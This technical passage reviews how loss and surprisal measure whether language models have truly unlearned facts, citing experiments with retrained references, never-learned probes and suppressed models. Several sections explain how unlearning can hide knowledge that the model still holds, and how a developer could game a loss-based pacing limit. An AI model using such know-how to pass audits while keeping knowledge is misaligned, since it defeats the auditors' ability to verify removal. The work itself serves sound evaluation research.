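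The same arithmetic suggests that a model memorizes very little of most pretraining text. A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one model mentioned by Morris and colleagues did, that would be 0.002 bits per token, or 0.4 bits for a passage of 200 tokens. Passages that recur often will get much more than this, and most others less. A formula they fitted to their own models predicts that once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, using its loss to tell training texts from unseen ones works no better than chance on average. Unlearning may therefore have no measurable drop in loss to reverse for a typical passage that a large model saw once.

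With less training data, loss can be very sensitive to whether a model was trained on a text. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a loss threshold identified training texts with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, even though they couldn't get the models to reproduce any of those texts.

However, the formula for memorization does not work after unlearning. The table applies it to one invented person's birth city, with a reference model that gives each of the twelve cities equal probability.

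| State of the model | Surprisal of the true city (bits) | Bits memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0.014 | 3.57 |
| Spreads probability evenly | 3.58 | 0 |
| Avoids the answer after training | 13.3 | 0 |

The formula never gives a score below zero, so ignorance and avoidance both score zero. It can also miss learning during ordinary training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model, on random sequences of 704 bits. One model began with a surprisal of 1,068 bits on such sequences. Training lowered this to about 840 bits even for unseen sequences, so the adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens. It still scored zero, because the formula only counts savings below 704 bits.

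The breakdown has a theoretical explanation. Morris and colleagues define memorization through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a text, where the description can use the trained model in any way. Nobody can compute this length in general, so they use total surprisal as a practical substitute. But surprisal is the length of only one possible description, and a shorter one may exist. If a model always makes the true birth city the least likely of the twelve, its surprisal is high, yet "the least likely city" is a very short description of the answer. Surprisal can therefore show that a model has at least a certain amount of information about a text, but not that it has no more.

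### Why these conditions fail for unlearning

Pretraining loss is a useful measure of progress because developers test their models on a large amount of new text, compare them on the same text, and train them all to minimize the loss. Unlearning tests usually violate at least one of these conditions.

Testing on new text prevents a model from scoring well by recitation, and using a large amount of it reduces the effect of chance. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 4 bits and tokens are independent, an average over 200 tokens has a standard error of 0.28 bits, compared with 0.004 bits over a million tokens. A forget set, by contrast, is text the model has already trained on, and there may be little of it. Maini and colleagues' smallest forget set has 40 questions. Even OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out code, according to Don't Worry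 About the Vase.

Models trained on different data can't be compared fairly just by measuring their loss on the same text, because one model's training data may resemble that text more closely. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on datasets from different years, so it uses benchmark questions instead of loss. An unlearning test, however, should detect the effect of certain training data, so the two models it compares must be alike in every other respect. A reference model retrained without that data comes close, but retraining a large model usually costs too much.

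The main difference is the direction of training. Pretraining pushes a model to use whatever information it has to lower its loss, so if a normally trained model has a high loss on a text, it probably lacks information that would have helped predict it. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to raise its loss on the forget set, so a high loss there no longer shows whether the model lacks the information or has only stopped using it. RMU also raises the loss, though only as a side effect.

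The same problem has come up in the debate over OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki suggested that developers could agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them better. Kaplan objected that changes in training could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A developer could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite because it gives some of the text a probability of zero.

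Larsen and colleagues think obvious tricks of this kind would probably be discovered. They suggest that auditors could inspect the training data and code, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But they also worry that a company might train on data that raises a model's perplexity in a way that's hard to undo. Auditors of unlearning face a similar problem even when the developer is honest, because unlearning methods often work by raising the loss on chosen text.

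### One name in 200 tokens

An average over a whole passage is also a weak measure because most of the tokens may have little to do with the knowledge being tested. This would be true even if nobody had trained the model to raise its loss. Imagine a 200-token leaflet about an invented village clock. Three tokens spell the name of the clockmaker, Ansel Trowbie, and the other 197, which cover details such as the opening hours and the climb up the tower, could appear in almost any leaflet. The table gives invented surprisals, in bits, for a model before unlearning and for two possible results of unlearning.

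| | Name (3 tokens) | Other 197 tokens | Total | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.3 | 600 | 600.3 | 3.00 |
| Name lost, fluency intact | 24.3 | 600 | 624.3 | 3.12 |
| Name kept, fluency damaged | 0.3 | 698.5 | 698.8 | 3.49 |

In the second row, unlearning has raised the surprisal of each of the name's three tokens by 8 bits. The model now gives each of these tokens 1/256 of its former probability, which makes the whole name nearly 17 million times less likely. But the 24 extra bits raise the average over 200 tokens by only 0.12 bits per token.

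The third row shows a model that has become slightly worse at predicting text in general. Half a bit more on each of the other 197 tokens raises the average by 0.49 bits, four times as much, although the model retains the knowledge of who made the clock. A test based on forget-set perplexity would rank this model as having had more knowledge removed. Bits per byte would give the same ranking, because all three totals are for the same text.

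A small change in average bits per token means much more when the text is long. In the leaflet, a difference of 0.12 bits per token amounts to one name. Over a large body of code, the same difference would amount to about half a year of progress at the recent rate for OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has fallen by the equivalent of about 0.23 bits per token a year.

Averaging surprisal over only the most surprising tokens, as Min-K% Prob does, may not help much. The most surprising 20% of the leaflet is 40 tokens. After unlearning, the three tokens of the name have a surprisal of 8.1 bits each and would probably be among them. If they replaced three tokens of 6 bits each, the average over the 40 would rise by only 0.16 bits.

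### Scoring only the answer

The obvious remedy is to average over only the tokens that carry the fact. In the leaflet, average surprisal on the name rises from 0.1 to 8.1 bits per token when the model loses the name, and stays at 0.1 when the model gets worse only at predicting the rest of the text. Kaleem scores a single token, the birth city, and Maini and colleagues score the answer but not the question.

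Small models with low-precision weights show how much the choice of measure can matter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) studied a collapse in which such models lost facts about individual people but kept their knowledge of the template that the texts followed. Its main measure of knowledge uses selected tokens. It also used a version of Morris and colleagues' approach, which needs no selection and compares how well a model compresses text about people in its training data with how well it compresses text about people outside it. The two measures differed by a fairly steady factor before the collapse but diverged sharply on the collapsed models. Among models with 25 million parameters, the measure without selection gave a collapsed model 0.567 and an earlier, uncollapsed one 0.557, so it did not detect the collapse. The main measure is also flawed, because it clips some values and seems to undercount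 what the collapsed models still know.

Answer-only scoring doesn't always get rid of dilution. If the answer is a full sentence, such as "The clock in the village tower was made by Ansel Trowbie", most of its tokens repeat the question and are easy to predict even without knowledge of the name. Names with several tokens cause a smaller problem, because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones. If the answer is San Francisco, a model without that knowledge may give "San" a low probability but "Francisco" a probability close to 1 once "San" is in the context. Averaging the surprisal of the two tokens would nearly halve the apparent effect. Kaleem's single-token cities avoid this problem.

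Someone also has to decide which tokens express the fact. That's easy for a birthplace or a clockmaker's name, but much harder for a biology paper, where the useful knowledge may come from combining several ordinary sentences.

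## What should the loss on forgotten text be compared with?

The right baseline for an unlearned model's surprisal is the surprisal the same model would show if it had never learned the fact. This baseline varies between models. On birth cities, Kaleem's retrained references averaged 9.0 nats for GPT-2 Small and 11.4 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. An average of 10 nats after unlearning would therefore suggest slight over-suppression in GPT-2 Small and slight remaining knowledge in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. An auditor can try to estimate the baseline from the original model, an earlier checkpoint, never-learned probes or a retrained reference.

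### Four baselines

The unlearned model's loss can always be compared with the original model's, but the original model contains the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. The comparison therefore shows that the loss has risen, but not how far it should rise.

The base model is a copy saved before the model trained on the forget set. Yoon and colleagues accept this checkpoint as a substitute when retraining is infeasible, if researchers state what it approximates and what it doesn't. But it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. In an experiment by Yang and Yeung, going back to the base model removed the forgotten facts completely, but the loss on the facts to be retained was 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for a retrained reference. And if the forgotten material was scattered through pretraining, no checkpoint cleanly predates it.

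Never-learned probes are easy to make, since anyone can invent more facts of the same kind. They are scored with the unlearned model, so general damage to the model raises their surprisal too. After NPO on GPT-2 Small, for example, the surprisal of the forgotten cities was 24 to 27 nats above Kaleem's reference, but only 8 to 10 of those nats were specific to the forgotten people. Probes rely on the assumption that the forgotten fact would have been as hard to guess as an invented one.

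Comparison with a retrained reference model needs no such assumption, because unlearning is defined by that comparison. But retraining is costly, so *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) excludes tests that require it from its experiments.

### A testbed where retraining is affordable

Yang and Yeung worked with small models and a few invented facts, so they could retrain for every comparison. They used nine open models from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2), none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each model with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells.

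In each cell, the injected model is the base model after further pretraining on four facts to forget and four to retain, with three wordings of each fact mixed into a good deal of ordinary text. It has learned all eight facts. The retrained reference starts from the same base model and trains on the same text without the four facts to forget. Another 16 facts of the same type, which no model trained on, serve as probes. The retained facts prevent an unlearning method from succeeding by restoring the base model.

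They then applied up to five unlearning methods to each injected model, with four settings of each. The first two were gradient ascent and NPO, both combined with training on the retained facts. The third trained the model to match the base model's predictions on forgotten facts and the injected model's on retained ones. The fourth subtracted the weight change produced by learning only the forgotten facts. The fifth, which suits only some architectures, switched off selected weights. This produced 820 unlearned models, which they call candidates.

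An auditor who has a retrained reference can still go wrong by comparing the two models on the wrong text. When Yang and Yeung measured closeness to the reference on the wordings used in training, some candidate models looked adequate, but their loss on held-out paraphrases was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, so some knowledge had survived. This is the opposite of the over-suppression in the birth-city experiment, where loss rose above the never-learned level, although Kaleem cites the two as the same phenomenon.

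### The reference fails a fixed threshold

A simple alternative to a baseline is a fixed pass mark. Yang and Yeung began with a certificate that had three conditions:

- a statistical screen finds no sign that the candidate still knows the forgotten facts;
- the loss on retained facts is at most 0.5 nats;
- the round-trip residual is at most 0.5 nats.

The round-trip residual measures how far the candidate's predictions differ from the injected model's on retained facts and ordinary text after the candidate relearns the forgotten facts. If unlearning removed those facts and nothing else, relearning them should recreate the injected model.

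Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions, but this is weak evidence against the unlearning methods because the thresholds were at fault. Yang and Yeung put the retrained reference through the same tests. It is a perfect result by the definition of unlearning, yet it met all three conditions in only 1 of 45 cells. It passed the screen in 43 cells, the retained-fact threshold in 11 and the round-trip threshold in 7.

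The injected model's results show that the retained-fact threshold was too strict. The model had learned the retained facts and nobody had tried to remove anything from it, yet it met the threshold in only 4 cells. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats, with a range of 0.24 to 4.45 across cells. Small models that have seen a fact in three wordings usually don't learn it well enough to get below half a nat.

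The injected model also failed the round trip in 31 cells, where training it again on facts it already knew changed its other predictions by more than 0.5 nats. Much of this change was due to the extra training. After 15 steps, the residual was 0.05 nats for GPT-2, 0.12 for SmolLM2 and 0.44 for Pythia, and it generally grew with more steps. For OLMo-2, it was between 1.4 and 2.1 nats no matter how brief the relearning was.

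Running a retrained reference through a proposed test is a useful check on the test. It's hard to see how anyone could have chosen sensible thresholds for these 45 cells without this check, because the loss on well-retained facts varied by a factor of almost 20.

### Two retrained references also differ

The reference is itself uncertain. Yang and Yeung picked one cell from each family and built the reference three times. They compared the resulting models fact by fact on held-out paraphrases and took the 90th percentile of the differences in loss. This percentile ranged from 0.82 nats in the most consistent family to 2.92 in Qwen2.5, with a median of 0.93. When two references differ by 0.93 nats, one gives the answer about 2.5 times the probability that the other does. At 2.92 nats, the factor is 18.5.

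A candidate that differs from the reference by less than this can't be distinguished from another retraining. The estimates are rough because each is based on three models from a single cell, but other experiments also found large differences. Cho and colleagues' three references for TOFU differed by about five nats on one guess. Kaleem compared three references for each model using AUROC, where 0.5 means they are indistinguishable. The scores were between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-2 Small, but for Qwen3 they ranged from 0.37 to 0.63 on answer probability and one other measure. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) recommends training the starting model several times with different seeds, then running the unlearning method several times on each version.

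Yang and Yeung used the retraining noise to set new thresholds. A candidate now passed if it came within its family's tolerance of the reference on forgotten facts, and if its damage on the other two measures exceeded the injected model's by no more than the same tolerance. Under these rules, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. Of the 38, 29 came from the Qwen2.5 family, which had the widest tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.82 nats for every family, only four candidates passed. A noisier reference widens the tolerance and makes passing easier, so a pass means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

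A further difficulty is that the effect of unlearning can depend on the order in which the model saw its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in sequence, changing only the position of the dataset to be unlearned, which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. After one pass of gradient ascent on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average log-probability of refusals had fallen by 7.9, 5.3 and 6.3 when that dataset came first, second and third, but by only 0.18 when it came last. The results of NPO and SimNPO also depended on the order.

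They prove a related result for a simple linear model. If two copies learn the same data in different orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, their predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one copy can stay close to any single retrained model. They conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed target for methods that use only the forget set. The result doesn't cover methods that also train on retained data, as most of those in Yang and Yeung's comparison do. An auditor can still measure how far a model is from one retrained with the stages in the same order, but must know what that order was.

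### Subtracting the base model's loss

Most auditors will have no retrained reference, so Yang and Yeung's screen combines two of the cheaper baselines. It compares forgotten facts with never-learned probes, after subtracting the base model's surprisal from each. Write S_C(x) for the surprisal that the candidate gives to fact x, and S_0(x) for the surprisal that the base model gives it. For each forgotten fact F and each probe P,

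Δ(F) = S_C(F) − S_0(F)

Δ(P) = S_C(P) − S_0(P)

If the candidate retains no knowledge of the forgotten facts, the two sets of differences should be similar. If the differences are lower for the forgotten facts, the candidate probably retains some knowledge of them. The table gives an invented example, in nats.

| Fact | Base model | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten: Imre Sask designed the Tollan bridge | 11 | 13 | +2 |
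| Probe: Orla Denth designed the Quell bridge | 7 | 13 | +6 |

Sask's name was already harder for the base model to predict than Denth's, perhaps because its parts are rarer. Later training and unlearning raised the surprisal of the unknown fact by 6 nats. If the candidate had forgotten the Tollan bridge, the surprisal of that fact should have risen by about the same amount, to 17 nats, but it's 4 nats lower. Without the subtraction, the candidate would seem to have forgotten the bridge, because the two facts have equal surprisal.

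Two similar designs give wrong answers. One scores the probes with the injected model instead of the candidate. Any general damage from unlearning then affects only the scores for the forgotten facts, where it looks like forgetting. The other subtracts the injected model's surprisal instead of the base model's. The injected model had learned the forgotten facts but not the probes, so even a perfectly unlearned model would show a large rise in surprisal on the forgotten facts and little on the probes. The base model had learned neither, so it can serve as the baseline for both.

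The screen is one-sided and tests only for remaining knowledge, so passing it doesn't show that a candidate is at the never-learned level. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% were demonstrably within 0.93 nats of their own probes.

### How many probes the screen needs

A screen of this kind can be too small to reject anything, however much a model remembers. Yang and Yeung derive the minimum size from the way rank tests work. Take m forgotten facts and n probes, and sort all m + n differences from lowest to highest. If the candidate knows no more about the forgotten facts than about the probes, their m differences are equally likely to land in any m of the places. The clearest possible sign of remaining knowledge is for them to fill the m lowest places. The probability of this happening by chance is

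smallest possible p-value = 1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n.

Testing many candidates at once calls for a stricter standard, since some would look guilty by luck. Under Holm's correction, a common way to set that standard, the test can't reject any of K candidates unless the lowest p-value is at most α/K, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. The screen can therefore reject a candidate only if

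C(m + n, m) ≥ K / α

At α = 0.05, cells with 20 candidates need at least 400 combinations, and cells with 16 need at least 320. The table shows what different numbers of probes achieve with four forgotten facts.

| Probes | Combinations | Smallest p-value | Enough for 16 candidates? | Enough for 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | No | No |
| 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes | Yes |
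| 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes | Yes |

With four probes, the exact test would pass all 820 candidate models, including any that could reproduce every forgotten fact. It rejected 498 of the same models when the number of probes was raised to 16.

Four probes would be enough to test a single candidate, since 70 is more than the 20 combinations needed when K is 1, but they are too few to screen a whole pool at once. Adding probes is much easier than adding forgotten facts, because an extra probe only has to be scored, while a longer list of forgotten facts requires training a different injected model. The condition is only a minimum. A test that meets it can detect a complete failure to forget but may miss a small amount of remaining knowledge.

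### When can probes replace a retrained reference?

Adding probes doesn't help if they set the wrong loss level for comparison. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when an auditor can do without a retrained model. The auditor wants to choose an adequate model from a pool of candidates. A candidate is adequate if it is close to the retrained model overall and its loss on the forgotten facts is at least as high as the retrained model's. The auditor never sees the retrained model, and must choose using only the candidates' losses on the forgotten facts, their round-trip residuals, and the injected model's losses on never-learned probes.

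The theorem states that a rule which always picks an adequate candidate exists if and only if these observations determine the reference's loss on the forgotten facts. It needs two assumptions:

- *Threshold separation.* If two situations give the auditor identical observations but have different reference levels, no candidate is adequate in both.
- *Residual soundness.* At least one candidate reaches the reference level, and among those that do, the one with the lowest round-trip residual is close to the reference.

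The proof has two cases. If the observations determine the level, the auditor can discard every candidate below it and choose the remaining one with the lowest residual, which is adequate by the second assumption. If they don't, two situations with different levels look identical to the auditor. Any rule must make the same choice in both, and by the first assumption that choice is wrong in at least one.

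Both assumptions are strong, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge. Threshold separation seems especially doubtful when the two levels are close together. If the reference level is 2.0 nats in one situation and 2.1 in the other, a candidate at 2.2 might be close enough to count as adequate in both, so the auditor would not need to know which situation was real. The theorem therefore matters most when the possible levels are far apart.

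A third assumption, counterfactual exchangeability, connects the theorem to probes. It requires that some known summary of the losses on never-learned probes, such as their average, equals the reference's loss on the forgotten facts. As written, it also requires the same summary of the injected model's losses on the forgotten facts to equal that value. This can't be right for an average, because the injected model has learned those facts and so has low losses on them. The argument uses only the requirement about probes.

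The theorem also doesn't quite describe the screen, because it uses the injected model's losses on the probes. The screen uses the candidate's losses instead, so that general damage isn't mistaken for forgetting. The theorem is better read as an account of what information is missing without a reference than as a guarantee that the screen works.

Exchangeability is plausible for arbitrary invented facts, since the retained data contain no information about them. It fails when the retained data imply the forgotten fact, because the retrained model can then partly work out the answer, and its loss is lower than on facts that nothing implies. The injected model behaves the same on the probes in both cases, so the probes can't show that the correct loss for comparison has dropped.

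### TOFU as a failing case

Facts about TOFU's invented authors can be inferred in this way. Yang and Yeung tested the version of the benchmark in which a small model, Phi-1.5, must forget a tenth of the authors, and used the official retrained model as the reference. Its loss on the forgotten answers was about 0.5 to 2 nats, while the probes, which were never-learned questions and answers, scored about 8. Their screen used 40 forgotten items and 40 probes, so the sample was large enough, and it rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs, with p-values as low as 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. A perfectly unlearned model would presumably have been rejected too, because it would score 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, far below the probes' 8.

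Some of the gap may come from style. The retrained model was trained on thousands of answers about the other authors, all written in much the same way. Probes that imitated this style more closely might score well below 8.

But the retrained model gets some of the content right. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether answers revealed specific information about the forgotten authors. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on every author revealed such information for 98.25% of direct questions. The retrained model, which had never trained on the forgotten authors, did so for 23.75%. When asked how Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender, the retrained model correctly answered that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community, which the question strongly hints at. When asked whether the romance writer Aysha Al-Hashim had tried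 other genres, it correctly suggested historical fiction, which is also the genre of at least one other TOFU author.

Models can also complete ordinary web text that was deleted from their pretraining data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained GPT-2-style models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch, but the new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted passages. Near-duplicates explained many cases, because a filter for exact matches misses a copy with one changed word. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the retrained models could still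 complete about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A retrained reference can therefore have low loss on deleted text, and equally low loss in an unlearned model may not mean that unlearning failed.

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has succeeded if the model can still work out the forgotten fact from what it retains. Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the answer if the retained data contain the information. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter goal called deep unlearning, under which nobody should be able to deduce the forgotten fact from the facts the model keeps. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the supporting facts and unlearning a selection of those too. Under the first goal, the baseline is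 the loss of a model retrained without the forget set. Under deep unlearning, the baseline model is retrained without the supporting facts as well, so its loss will usually be higher.

### Estimating the headroom

An auditor would like to know in advance which kind of fact is at issue. Yang and Yeung define headroom as the amount by which the retrained reference's loss on the forgotten facts exceeds the injected model's:

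headroom = S_reference(F) − S_injected(F)

Large headroom means that the model learned something from the forget set that it couldn't have worked out otherwise. Headroom near zero means that the retained data supply the answer anyway. Since the reference is unavailable, they replace it with the base model and put the supporting evidence in the prompt:

estimated headroom = S_0(F, given the evidence) − S_injected(F)

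Suppose the forgotten fact is that Edda Pellow keeps the Dunmarrow lighthouse. One sentence in the retained text calls the keeper Old Pell, and another identifies Old Pell as Edda Pellow. The answer's surprisal under the base model might be 10 nats without those two sentences in the prompt and 1.5 nats with them. If its surprisal under the injected model is 0.5 nats, the estimated headroom is 1 nat. Without the supporting sentences, the estimate would be 9.5 nats.

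To test the estimate, Yang and Yeung built chains of aliases like this one and varied how much of each chain the retained data contained. Across five levels of support and five seeds, with a retrained reference for each, the estimated and true headroom had a Spearman correlation of 0.97, which means the estimate ranked the cases almost perfectly. The estimated values were less accurate. They were off by 1.7 nats on average, which is more than the difference between two retrained models in a typical family. Yang and Yeung use the estimate only to tell inferable facts from the rest, and found that among facts of one kind it didn't predict how well their selection method would do.

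The estimate also requires the auditor to know what the supporting evidence is. This was easy with alias chains that the experimenters had written. In a real corpus, somebody would have to find the evidence, and anything they missed would make the headroom look larger than it is.

Reading evidence in a prompt also differs from training on it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), GPT-3.5 learned only the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and various known cities. It could then often answer questions about the city's country and food, which showed it had worked out that the city was Paris. When the researchers instead put up to 200 such clues in the prompt, the model did worse on this task and on the four others they tried. A model trained on many faint clues could therefore infer a fact more easily than the headroom estimate suggests.

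### Hazardous facts that follow from ordinary science

Yang and Yeung tested only harmless invented facts, so applying their results to hazardous knowledge requires inference. The results would be relevant if some hazardous facts follow from science that a developer wants the model to keep. *Connecting the Dots* suggests in its opening pages that descriptions of standard laboratory protocols could contain implicit evidence for a fact that a developer had deleted everywhere else. Its experiments don't test such a case, and the models' ability to infer facts from implicit evidence was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex patterns.

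If a model can infer some hazardous facts from the knowledge it retains, the correct baseline loss for those facts is lower than the loss on never-learned probes. Such probes state invented facts about invented substances, which lack the many connections that real facts have to the rest of chemistry. A model that had unlearned the hazardous documents perfectly could therefore fail a comparison with the probes, as a perfect model would on TOFU. Raising its loss to the probes' level would require suppressing conclusions that its retained knowledge still supports, or damaging that knowledge.

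The baseline probably also depends on the model's capability. GPT-4 inferred more than GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a related form of inference in GPT-4o but none in the smaller GPT-4o mini. A stronger model retrained without the hazardous documents might therefore have a lower loss on the hazardous facts than a weaker one would. If so, one of the substitutes Yoon and colleagues suggest, a smaller-scale retraining study, could set the expected loss too high for the large model.

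Headroom would be hard to estimate here because the auditor would need both a base model not yet trained on the hazardous material and the scattered evidence that implies each fact. Models trained from the start on filtered data are the closest available reference.

A model that matches its retrained reference may still be able to produce a hazardous fact, so a developer who wants to prevent that needs a stricter target. The developer has to either remove some of the supporting science as well or accept a model that could work out the fact but does not state it.

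## How well does loss separate forgotten facts from facts the model never saw?

With a baseline for facts the model never learned, an auditor can use loss to ask whether someone has applied an unlearning method and whether the model still has the fact. Surprisal below the baseline suggests that the knowledge remains, unless the model can infer the fact. Surprisal well above it suggests that something has lowered the answer's probability, but the fact may be either gone or still intact in the lower layers.

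### Models that hold, lack or suppress a fact

Kaleem designed the birth-city experiment to find out which tests can tell suppression from absence. He needed models whose contents he already knew, so he built three kinds from both GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base:

- *Present.* This model trained on the birthplaces of 108 invented people, in six wordings each, until it named almost every city correctly.
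- *Absent.* This is the retrained reference, which made the same number of passes over the data without the 48 people to be forgotten. It named their cities correctly 2% to 6% of the time, about as often as a guesser would.
- *Suppressed.* This is the present model after NPO had changed only its top blocks. The frozen blocks below still encode the birthplaces. Kaleem made two such models from GPT-2 Small and three from Qwen3.

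If a test can't separate models whose knowledge was suppressed from models that never had it, it can't certify removal by any real unlearning method. Kaleem also ran NPO and gradient difference on all the blocks, and RMU, which changed weights in only three. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained facts.

An unlearning run can take a model from barely changed to ruined, so Kaleem compared all the models at a similar point. He took the earliest checkpoint that named at most 15% of the forgotten cities, kept at least 80% of the present model's accuracy on retained people, and had a perplexity on ordinary sentences no more than 1.2 times the present model's. Several runs never met these criteria. Gradient difference failed on both models, and so did one of the three NPO runs on GPT-2 Small. RMU never brought GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the forgotten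 people below 99% without damaging the model too much. For NPO on Qwen3, Kaleem relaxed the perplexity limit to 1.35 after the first attempt failed.

### Accuracy misses what log-probability catches

Accuracy barely distinguished the suppressed models from the absent ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the training wordings and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Kaleem chose each checkpoint for its low accuracy on the forgotten people, which partly explains the result on the training wordings. He didn't use the paraphrases to choose checkpoints, so the result on them is better evidence that ordinary questions would not identify the suppressed models.

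The log-probability of the true city separated forgotten facts from facts the model never saw. For all 11 unlearned models that reached the comparison point, its AUROC against the absent model was between 0.10 and 0.17. This means that if each model scores a randomly chosen forgotten person, the unlearned model gives the true city the lower probability 83% to 90% of the time. The absent model gives the lower probability in the remaining cases, so a single answer is weak evidence about one person, and the test works much better on a group of facts.

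The table shows how far the surprisal of the true cities rose above the average for the absent models, which was 9.0 nats for GPT-2 Small and 11.4 for Qwen3. Kaleem measured general damage on the 48 people no model had learned about. The rest of the rise is specific to the forgotten people.

| Model | Total rise (nats) | General damage | Specific to forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Small** | | | |
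| Suppressed, top block trained | 36.8 | 14.1 | 22.7 |
| Suppressed, top 3 blocks trained | 18.6 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| NPO, first run | 23.7 | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| NPO, second run | 26.5 | 16.8 | 9.7 |
| **Qwen3-0.6B-Base** | | | |
| Suppressed, top block trained, first run | 59.4 | 20.6 | 38.8 |
| Suppressed, top block trained, second run | 60.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 |
| Suppressed, top 7 blocks trained | 57.7 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
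| NPO, first run | 37.6 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| NPO, second run | 46.1 | 14.6 | 31.5 |
| NPO, third run | 23.2 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| RMU | 7.8 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The AUROC figures compare each model with an undamaged reference, so they include the general damage and make the test look more specific than it is. But the part specific to the forgotten people had a 95% interval entirely above zero in every model, and for RMU it made up most of the total.

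All but one of the models in the table were made with NPO, including Kaleem's suppressed models. NPO directly trains a model to raise the loss that the test measures, so the only independent case is a single RMU run on one model, which produced the smallest rise.

### A large rise says little about what remains

In GPT-2 Small, the size of the rise did not separate the models that certainly still held the facts from the rest. The suppressed model with three trained blocks had a specific rise of 8.6 nats, between the 7.8 and 9.7 of the two ordinary NPO runs. Its frozen layers still encode all the birthplaces. For the two NPO models, Kaleem's tests of their internals and of how fast they relearned gave conflicting results about whether the facts remained. In Qwen3, the suppressed models had the largest rises. If anything, this runs against the usual reading of a loss test, because the models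 with the highest loss on the forgotten facts were certain to have kept them.

Over-suppression is therefore evidence that a model has undergone unlearning. A further control, running NPO on an absent model that never learned the birthplaces, would make this clearer. NPO would still lower the probability of the true cities, and the log-probability test would presumably flag the result, although the model had nothing to forget. (NPO would also teach the model something about the answers, in negative form, because it uses the true cities as the targets to suppress.) Kaleem's comparison doesn't include this control, so it can't separate NPO's effect on a stored fact from its effect on a fact the model never learned.

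For some purposes, evidence that a model has undergone unlearning is enough. A regulator, for example, might want to know whether a developer has done anything about a deletion request. The test requires the probability the model assigns to the answer and a matched model that never learned the facts, but it doesn't require access to the weights.

It's also unclear how far these results extend. The models have 124 million and 596 million parameters, the answers are single tokens, and there are only 48 forgotten people per model. Freezing the lower blocks is only one way to hide a fact. Facts that a large model learned from many documents during pretraining could behave differently.

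### A screen for remaining knowledge

Yang and Yeung built their screen, which compares forgotten facts with never-learned probes, for the other question. They tested it on six families of wordings that they had held out of all training and tuning and scored only once. The screen rejected the injected model, which still knew the forgotten facts, in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained reference in 44. They also blended the weights of the two models in different proportions, and the screen accepted the blends more often the closer they were to the reference.

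This is about as good as one could hope for at the two extremes. But real candidates lie between them, and only 28% of the 322 that passed were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts (95% interval 23% to 34%). A candidate counted as equivalent only if there was enough evidence that the surprisal of its forgotten facts was within 0.93 nats of that of its probes, in either direction. Candidates with too little evidence therefore failed, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

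Some of the other 72% may have failed because each cell had only four forgotten facts, too few to establish much. The size of the gaps suggests that the small sample isn't the whole explanation. Among the candidates that passed the screen, the median gap between forgotten facts and probes was 1.93 nats, a factor of about 7 in probability and twice the tolerance. These gaps are absolute values, so they combine candidates that kept a little knowledge with candidates that were over-suppressed.

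The screen can't detect over-suppression because it tests in only one direction. To show this, Yang and Yeung subtracted a fixed penalty from the injected model's scores for the forgotten answers just before the output. Although this removed nothing from the model, the model passed the screen in 28 of the 45 cells. Kaleem's test would probably have flagged many of these, if the penalty was large compared with the differences between retrained models.

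### The same gap with opposite signs

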